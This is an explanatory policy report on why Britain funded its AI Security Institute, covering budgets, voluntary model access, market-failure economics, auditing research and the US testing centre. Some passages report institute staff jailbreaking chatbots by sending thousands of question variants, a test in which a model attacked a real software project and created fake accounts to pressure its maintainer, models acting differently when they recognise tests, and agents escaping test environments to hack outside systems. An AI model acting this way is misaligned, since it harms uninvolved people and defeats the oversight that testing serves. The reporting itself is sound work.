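According to the expert-influence explanation, a few well-placed people persuaded ministers to fund testing and then shaped what ministers funded. Few people in government understood advanced AI, so someone who did could tell ministers what the problem was, propose a remedy, recruit specialists and deal with the companies. For this explanation to be correct, these people must have held their views before the decision and caused it to move towards those views.

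Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, advised Sunak and Donelan on developing the taskforce from April 2023 until they found a permanent chair. TIME's profile of him credits him with helping design the taskforce, which is the best direct evidence that an outsider influenced it.

Hogarth had the most visible effect on the taskforce's purpose. In April 2023 he had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that companies should slow the race to build "God-like" AI, and on his appointment in June he said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government gave him the kind of delegated authority it had given its Covid-19 vaccine taskforce, so he could hire and make decisions quickly. Within five months the taskforce's purpose had changed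 from largely adopting AI to testing it.

According to the AI Security Institute, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, both previously served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung had earlier led OpenAI's governance team, and she also served as the institute's chief technology officer. Their backgrounds help explain why the institute resembles a start-up more than a Whitehall department, and perhaps why companies were willing to work with it.

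It is harder to show that the experts caused the decision. Sunak picked them, and a prime minister who already wanted Britain to lead on AI safety would naturally choose people who agreed. The developers' warning, the extinction statement and Hogarth's appointment also all came within about four weeks, so their effects are hard to separate.

Some of the experts had ties to the developers. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. This must have cost him a considerable sum, since the company's valuation rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a prospective $900 billion by May 2026. Clifford took a senior post at Anthropic in September 2026, leading its dealings with governments outside the United States. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek article on the revolving door between government and technology companies, records that Sunak himself has taken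 advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that working for Anthropic while chairing a public research funder would be a clear conflict of interest for Clifford. Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later, although McDonald (2026), the science minister, agreed that he could stay until November while the government sought a successor. A job taken in 2026 is weak evidence about advice given in 2023, but it does suggest that developers and the government's advisers belonged to a small circle, in which a minister could hear a developer's concern as an expert's opinion.

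### A new name and a steadier budget

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out his other changes. The institute would have a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

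Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had concentrated on security from the start. That is only partly true, because the founding paper's four priorities for early tests included effects on society, such as biased outputs and harm to democracy. Ministers narrowed the institute's remit but did not confine it to weapons and hacking, and it has kept studying how chatbots sway political opinions. Britain wanted the AI companies' business as well as their cooperation. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of its AI in public services.

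Published budget figures look inconsistent because some are annual and others cover several years. In the founding paper, ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the June 2025 spending review allotted the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's plan to promote AI. In October, the science department published the annual amounts (DSIT, 2025).

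| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £100 million | Initial funding for the taskforce, announced in April 2023 |
| £66 million | The institute's budget for 2025–26 |
| £60 million a year | Its planned budget for each of the four years from April 2026 |
| £240 million | Those four years added together |
| £306 million | All five years from April 2025 |
| £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026 |

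The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million a year, which matches 2025–26 but not the later plans. The New York Times profile gives a total of £360 million. The five years from April 2025 account for £306 million of that, and the other £54 million may be earlier spending, though the profile has no breakdown. The profile came out five months before the extra £120 million of October 2026, so its total is not the sum of that money and the £240 million.

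DSIT described the later sums as enough "to maintain current operations". They were 9 per cent lower in cash terms than in 2025–26, and inflation would make the real cut larger. The same table lists £558 million over the four years for the National Measurement System, the British programme closest to the work of America's old Bureau of Standards. In mid-2025, then, ministers regarded AI testing as a settled but fairly modest public service.

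Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the science department, moved the institute into a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet, and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. On 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. If the Treasury spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

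The increase followed several incidents involving AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions an OpenAI model that had hacked an Australian government health website, and the shutdown of many websites two days earlier, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The government said the spending would protect infrastructure, public services and businesses.

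### Access by agreement

No British law requires a developer to give the institute a model, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements, and each developer decides what to do about the findings. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

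In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access, contrary to what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. Research Professional News noted that the committee also praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team. Access improved later that year, and in November the British and American institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

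Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the institute's access has improved. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's website describes privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training secret.

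In 2026 reporters watched the institute's staff get past a chatbot's safeguards, as they have with every leading model they have tested. The staff asked the chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of variations of the question until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Developers get free, skilled criticism of their safeguards. The public learns much less about how well the repairs work, because the institute shares a good deal of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

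Other tests measure what AI systems can do, and ministers have been at least as interested in the results as developers have. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, highlights a finding that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers cited them almost immediately in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned companies that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

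The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so it cannot stop a release. In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She noted that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, wanted compulsory vetting. The institute was never designed to do what Dodds wanted, but MPs who want more than advice have good reason to complain about its design.

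### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the institute was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's account, reported in Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, institute staff had removed the model's safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet. The institute found that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

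The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though the same model often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately. A clearer warning in the instructions would therefore probably not have prevented the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, which would make the results a poorer guide to how they behave outside tests.

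Tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative when safeguards are off and the surroundings are realistic, but these conditions also make accidents more likely. A sealed imitation of the internet protects outsiders, but a model may detect that it is fake. In this case, the maintainer of a software project bore part of the risk without agreeing to it. Ministers had justified public testing partly by the harm that private companies might do to others, but a public laboratory can cause the same kind of harm.

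Private testers have had similar accidents, some worse. OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Onwurah's letter. Anthropic has admitted that its agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In October Narayan promised amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The July test is a good reason to apply such rules to the government's own testers too.

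### Washington asks to go first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, its most advanced model for cyber security and biology, and gave access only to vetted organisations in the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first Anthropic model that the AI Security Institute had not been able to test before release. Anthropic gave no reason for excluding the institute.

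Two explanations for the restriction circulated. One was the July test, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic never connected the two. The other was a suspicion among some British officials that the American government had asked for the restriction. That June, the American government had imposed export controls that temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's leading models. In August, according to the Financial Times, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent study of the risk of losing access to new models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* repeats the newspaper's reporting and stresses that nobody had confirmed the suspicion. The second explanation is more plausible because Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, not just the one that had run the July test.

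On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An American official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies", and that the policy covered every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

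The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as de Zoete told a Commons committee in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This is consistent with the American official's account if American testers saw Astra first. The request may therefore have been more about the order of testing than about shutting Britain out, although a tester who has to wait until after a model's release can't help fix it beforehand.

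On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the American government but did not name the other models, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. So the announcement confirmed that the institute was testing new models again, but left unclear whether it got them before release and whether Britain had regained everything the White House had asked the companies to hold back. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was, The Indian Express reported.

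### Why Britain pays the most

The institute's £60 million for 2026–27 is about $80 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times profile. The American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States, so if governments funded testing mainly to serve their own developers, the United States would probably spend more than Britain.

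Britain's position as a customer for other countries' AI explains the pattern better. Its hospitals, banks and ministries are exposed to American models that it does not control, and a respected laboratory gives it information and some influence that it would otherwise lack. Burnham used the institute this way in September 2026, when he offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI at the United Nations. But funding the institute did not give Britain a right to test those models. The White House could interrupt the institute's access with a request to two companies, and a larger British budget would not have prevented it.

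Google DeepMind complicates the comparison because Google owns it but its headquarters are in London. Whether Britain hosts a major developer therefore depends on whether ownership or location counts for more. DeepMind's chief executive was at the 2023 meeting in Downing Street, but there is no public sign that the company asked for the institute, which tests the models of DeepMind's American rivals just as hard. A government might still reasonably spend money to help a laboratory that employs many of the country's scientists. DeepMind's presence may have helped Britain get Gemini 4 Argon in October, or the American request may not have covered Google.

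Developers' needs therefore explain how the institute operates better than why Britain founded it. Voluntary access, confidential results and the institute's lack of power to block a release all suit developers, who also receive useful work free, although Sunak's wish to avoid regulation would have produced much the same design. As a reason for founding the institute, developers' needs are less convincing because the first £100 million came before the meeting with the three chief executives, and some companies were slow to hand over their models once the institute existed.

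Market failure is a better-supported explanation, because ministers described the gap in private testing when they made the taskforce permanent. That argument seems to call for mandatory testing, but ministers left testing voluntary, so a careless developer can still decline. Imitation explains little, because Britain had no foreign institute to copy and used its own vaccine taskforce as the model. Public demand is a weak explanation for the funding in 2023. It is more credible for the funding in October 2026, which came after the prime minister had faced questions in the Commons about the withheld Anthropic model and the dangers of AI. However, ministers presented that money as part of a package against cyber and biological threats.

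National security is the only explanation that becomes stronger over time. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in a review of defence and foreign policy in March 2023, although the plan they announced a month later was mostly about growth. By November security was one of their main arguments for a state laboratory, by 2025 it was in the institute's name, and in 2026 it led to the largest increase in the institute's budget. National security does not explain why a fund for adopting AI became a testing team between April and November 2023. The influence of experts fits that decision best, and the developers' warnings fit it almost as well.

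## Britain's private assurance market and the market failure argument

When ministers made Britain's AI taskforce permanent in 2023, they argued that private testing of the most advanced models was inadequate. They said less about why companies rich enough to build such models would test them too little. Economics offers four reasons, which also apply to the private firms paid to check AI systems. In 2025 the British government studied those firms, found several of the same problems, and decided to support the firms rather than do their work itself.

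### Why private testing falls short

Much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who never used it. Economists call such harm an externality, and it leads developers to test less than those people would want. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, opposes a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but he agrees that any sound system must make developers bear some of the cost of this harm.

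Test results are also partly a public good: many people can use them at once, and it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. If one developer finds a reliable way to check whether a model can help someone make a virus, its rivals can copy the method and the public is safer. The developer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. It could keep the method secret, but then its rivals would have to repeat the work.

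Another problem with paying an outside auditor is that buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an audit. Two reports may look alike even if one auditor spent two months attacking the model and the other asked it a standard list of questions, so buyers will tend to choose the cheaper auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar problem among developers, because careless companies can make much the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety.

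The auditor may also have reason to please the company that pays it, since the company might not hire it again after a harsh report. Even testers that take no money from developers need the developers' permission to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this may lead some to soften their criticism.

Markets correct some of this without government help. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that companies may pay for checks voluntarily to protect their reputations and win customers' trust, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. These incentives should work best for failures that customers notice, and less well when a stranger suffers harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. Insurers could also insist on testing, as American fire insurers did with electrical wiring. But in February 2025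 an interviewee in *Where are we now with AI assurance*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, said that companies could still get insurance without having their AI checked.

### A £5 million test

Suppose a new test would show whether AI models can help someone attack a water company. It would cost £5 million to design and run. Four developers would each gain £2 million from the results, mostly by fixing faults before customers find them. The test would also lower the chance of a £2 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth £20 million to the public. The total benefit would be £28 million, which is £23 million more than the cost.

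No developer will pay for this test alone, because it would spend £5 million to gain £2 million. If all four shared the bill, each would pay £1.25 million and come out £750,000 ahead. But three could also split the cost, at about £1.67 million each, and still gain a little. Each developer therefore has a reason to refuse to pay and hope the other three will. A binding contract between all four would solve this.

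Even a binding contract works only because the test is fairly cheap. If the test cost £10 million, the developers' combined gain of £8 million would not cover it, although the benefit to the public would still make it well worth running.

A law could require developers to have the test done, so that none could refuse to pay. Each would again pay £1.25 million if the law let them share one £5 million test, but they would spend £20 million in total if each had to commission its own. The government could also subsidise the test without covering the full cost. If it contributed slightly more than £3 million, a single developer would gain enough from the test to pay the rest. Alternatively, the government could run the test in a public laboratory and give everyone the results.

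| Remedy | Developers' combined net gain | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fee | £3 million | £20 million |
| Legal duty, one shared test | £3 million | £20 million |
| Legal duty, four separate tests | −£12 million | £20 million |
| Subsidy of £3.5 million to one developer | £6.5 million | £16.5 million |
| Public laboratory, paid for from taxes | £8 million | £15 million |

Except for the four separate tests, every remedy produces the same total gain of £23 million, but they differ in who pays. Developers do best when taxpayers fund a laboratory. A government trying only to correct a market failure could therefore choose the arrangement developers prefer, which makes it harder to distinguish the market failure explanation from the developer-needs explanation.

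The economic argument supports making sure that someone runs the test, but it doesn't show that public employees should do it. The case for a public laboratory is stronger when the test depends on secret knowledge about weapons, or when officials can't check a test without repeating most of it, since a subsidy or a legal duty might then lead to shoddy work. Private firms can do routine, easily checked work under a legal duty or with a subsidy. Governments also have to guess at the expected public loss, so they can't calculate how much testing to buy as neatly as this example suggests.

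### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The example assumes that whoever runs the test reports the results honestly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens when auditors have a reason to misreport. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing.

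Strict rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors seem to have skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecked ones.

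Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The gap between audits and rechecks was especially wide for particles in smoke, where auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit and the rechecks found 59 per cent. The new rules made false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

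Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

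The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But auditors started reporting noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state, using software to choose the auditors. Plants now pay a fixed price.

The auditors in Gujarat were private throughout. The experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, rechecking the auditor's work, and having a regulator who will act on the results. It offers no evidence that government employees would have done the audits better.

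The reform would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but few organisations can test frontier models and few companies build them, so random assignment would keep pairing the same testers and developers. An engineer can also measure a factory's smoke again with the same instruments, whereas a second AI tester needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer controls.

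### What Britain found in its private market

In November 2024 the British government published its first survey of the market for AI assurance, meaning services that check and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) counted 524 firms in Britain, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy and employed around 12,500 people. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and most of these were small. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms, so many of the firms in the assurance market also build AI. DSIT thought this might be because developers have the best view of how models work.

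Buyers often did not know what they needed. Of the businesses DSIT asked, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most customers seemed to want assurance mainly to protect their reputations. Members of the public in DSIT's small focus groups said they would not trust checks carried out only by a profit-making developer.

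The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) diagnosed four problems among independent providers:

- **Quality.** Customers could not easily tell good services from bad ones. Technical standards were unfinished, and none of the existing certificates came from a body that Britain's national accreditation service had approved.
- **Skills.** Auditors need to understand machine learning, law and technical standards, and firms struggled to find people who did.
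- **Information access.** Clients were reluctant to share models, training data or internal records, partly to protect commercial secrets.
- **Innovation.** Independent firms saw little of how developers built their systems, and the incentives to invest in new ways of testing were "weak".

Two of these problems fit the economic argument closely. Unclear quality makes it hard for buyers to judge an audit, and firms will invest too little in new tests if others can copy them. But ministers did not list auditors' dependence on their clients as a separate problem. This is a serious omission, since better-trained auditors would still have reason to please the companies that pay them. Ministers also left out harm to outsiders, perhaps because the roadmap was largely a plan for economic growth.

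The government chose modest remedies. It planned to convene a group of organisations to develop an AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. The group would also work out what information auditors require from clients. An £11 million fund, less than a fifth of the UK institute's annual funding, would open in spring 2026 to pay for new testing methods.

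Ministers also considered certifying auditing methods or accrediting whole firms, but judged the market too young for either to achieve much. Certification can be slow and expensive, and in cybersecurity it has typically taken six months to a year. A certificate might also give the impression that experts agreed on how to test AI when they did not.

The roadmap relied mostly on making assurance more attractive to buyers and did not require anyone to buy an audit. In 2024, DSIT had still expected binding requirements for the few companies building the most powerful models, which might have given auditors some guaranteed customers.

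Ministers had a commercial reason to support these firms rather than compete with them. CDEI, the government's data ethics centre, had already predicted in an earlier roadmap that AI assurance would become a significant industry in which Britain could excel. By 2025 the government thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. But the market remains immature. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (March 2026) reported that various factors still limited both supply and demand.

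### Why Britain also built a laboratory

Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023 and a Labour government published the roadmap in 2025, so ministers did not choose between a laboratory and a private market in a single decision. The roadmap describes the institute's work as narrower than assurance, because the institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI while assurance firms deal with everyone who builds or uses AI.

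There are good economic reasons to treat frontier models differently from the AI systems that ordinary businesses buy. A bank that buys a faulty system for assessing loans will bear some of the losses itself, so it has a reason to pay for a decent check. If a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital, the developer and its paying customers may lose little. A public laboratory also could not inspect every AI system that British employers and banks use, but it can test models from a handful of leading developers.

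The government also has an advantage in getting access to secret information. Private auditors already have trouble getting commercial information, let alone the very sensitive knowledge that ministers cited in 2023. In older industries, Stein and colleagues found more public testing where harm and secrecy were greater. That pattern fits frontier models better than recruitment software.

The division is less neat than the roadmap suggests, because the £11 million fund is for methods of dealing with risks from "high-capability AI systems", which are also the institute's concern. The institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, on secure computing environments that let outsiders test a model without taking a copy. Private auditors could eventually use the same technology, so this work may help make private testing more practical.

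The British government found private testing unreliable or insufficient in both markets, but built a laboratory in only one. Market failure therefore helps to explain why the government acted in both, but not why it chose different remedies. National security is the most plausible reason for the difference, although the small number of frontier developers also made a laboratory feasible.

### The case for private auditors

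*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would rely on private auditors even for the most advanced models, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligent auditors. Each audit would carry one of four levels to show how much confidence it deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

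The proposal includes several safeguards against auditors trying to please their clients. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and staff would have to wait before moving between the two. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit body with government backing would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board has supervised company auditors since the Enron scandal.

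Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could replace payments from the audited company, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend one. They therefore leave open who should pay the auditor, which was one of the main things the Gujarat reform changed.

Ball, also an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a more detailed plan of his own in 2025. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. In return, people could not sue a certified developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

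The plan draws on a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch to another. Competition is supposed to make regulators cheaper and more inventive. Ball thinks it would also let different bodies specialise, such as in open models or robotics.

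A developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it had certified. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could similarly strike off a dishonest auditor and cancel its reports for other plants, but this threat did little to keep auditors honest. Ball's commission would also review the private bodies periodically, which might make the threat more credible, but only if its staff could recognise a bad audit.

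The protection from lawsuits also removes one way of making developers pay for harm to outsiders. If courts made each of the four developers in the invented example responsible for a quarter of the £20 million expected loss, each would gain £7 million from a £5 million test and could justify paying for it alone. Ball objects that courts are unpredictable and costly, with only about half of the compensation in such cases reaching victims. He also argues that developers of a technology with so many uses can't reasonably answer for everything their customers do with it. If he is right, the private bodies' standards would have to replace the threat of lawsuits in limiting harm to outsiders.

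### Government failure

Even if a market works badly, a government might not do better, an objection Ball makes at length. Companies can come to dominate a regulator without corruption, because its officials talk to them constantly and depend on their expertise. Professions that fear competition from AI, such as law and medicine, might also press a central regulator to hold the technology back. Agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly, and politicians may underfund them even when they support the work. Ball's example is the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It had support from both parties but lacked funds and used outdated computer systems.

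He also doubts that developers would trust a public body with their secrets, since another part of government might use the information against them. The White House's request to withhold models from the UK institute showed that relations between governments can also disrupt public testing, even when the testers are competent.

Much of Ball's criticism, however, is about a regulator that can impose rules on developers. Lobbyists have less to gain from influencing a laboratory that cannot block or delay a product. Ball also concedes that the British and American institutes hired able specialists despite the usual limits on government pay. Staff figures support this. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the private tester METR at roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

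Britain has also funded its institute fairly generously, so underfunding is not inevitable. But that is one example covering three years, and a later government could cut the institute's budget or change its purpose. The private proposals have an advantage here, because several private auditors would make the system less dependent on any one minister.

Public testers also depend on developers to some extent. The UK institute relies on developers to grant it access voluntarily, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. A legal right of access would help both public and private testers.

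A government that relied on private auditors would still need its own experts. Officials would have to decide which auditors to license and notice when their work was poor, which would probably be difficult for people who had never tested a model. A public laboratory could recheck a sample of private audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and leave most of the routine work to private firms.

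## The United States testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Ball's warning that politicians may underfund an agency they support fits the American testing centre well. The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and like its British counterpart, it relied on developers to cooperate.

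Biden's officials gave the institute a broad purpose. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, discussed guidelines for safety and security, engagement with civil society and business, and cooperation with allies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024, and that November the American and British institutes published their joint test of an Anthropic model. National security was already one of the government's aims for AI, but Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the subject also covered talent, safe development and international governance, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

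### A new purpose under Trump

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, his administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the institute's staff had not been invited (Axios, *How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025). Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, general support in the technology industry and its staff's technical expertise. Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed an agreement with the institute, although Musk was leading the cost-cutting drive that threatened it.

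In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards. The bigger change was to the centre's focus. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, it would now assess how foreign AI systems might affect American interests, and work with the defence and intelligence agencies. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

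A presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus as of March 2026: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, securing American AI when people use it, and protecting it from adversaries. Only the fourth, securing AI in use, comes close to the original idea of finding out whether American models are safe.

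The centre published its first assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and another, of the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, in May 2026. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that, when released, it was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. Overall, it was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December, and at hacking it matched an Anthropic model from February. It also seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open models. But NIST warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if the model resists trick questions well.

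Tests of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's are easier to arrange than tests of American models. The centre can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and it can publish a bad result without losing a partner's goodwill. The results also have a commercial use. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the DeepSeek work for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

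### More work on the same budget

The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Over that time, the number of large American developers it had agreements with rose from two to five. NIST also lists a project to help the government evaluate AI before buying it, a collaboration with OpenMined on private testing, and guidance on the statistics of model tests.

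Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. The UK institute still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The publication Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6 and with the Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British testers and none discovered by the American ones. The Americans may have reported theirs privately, so the comparison is better evidence of visible work than of skill. The American centre employs some well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

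In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote in support of funding for NIST and the centre, arguing mostly that it would help American innovation and competitiveness. The same month, Anthropic announced a model that gave politicians a more urgent reason to care about testing.

### How Mythos Preview changed policy

Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Defenders could use this ability to repair flaws, and attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had anything similar.

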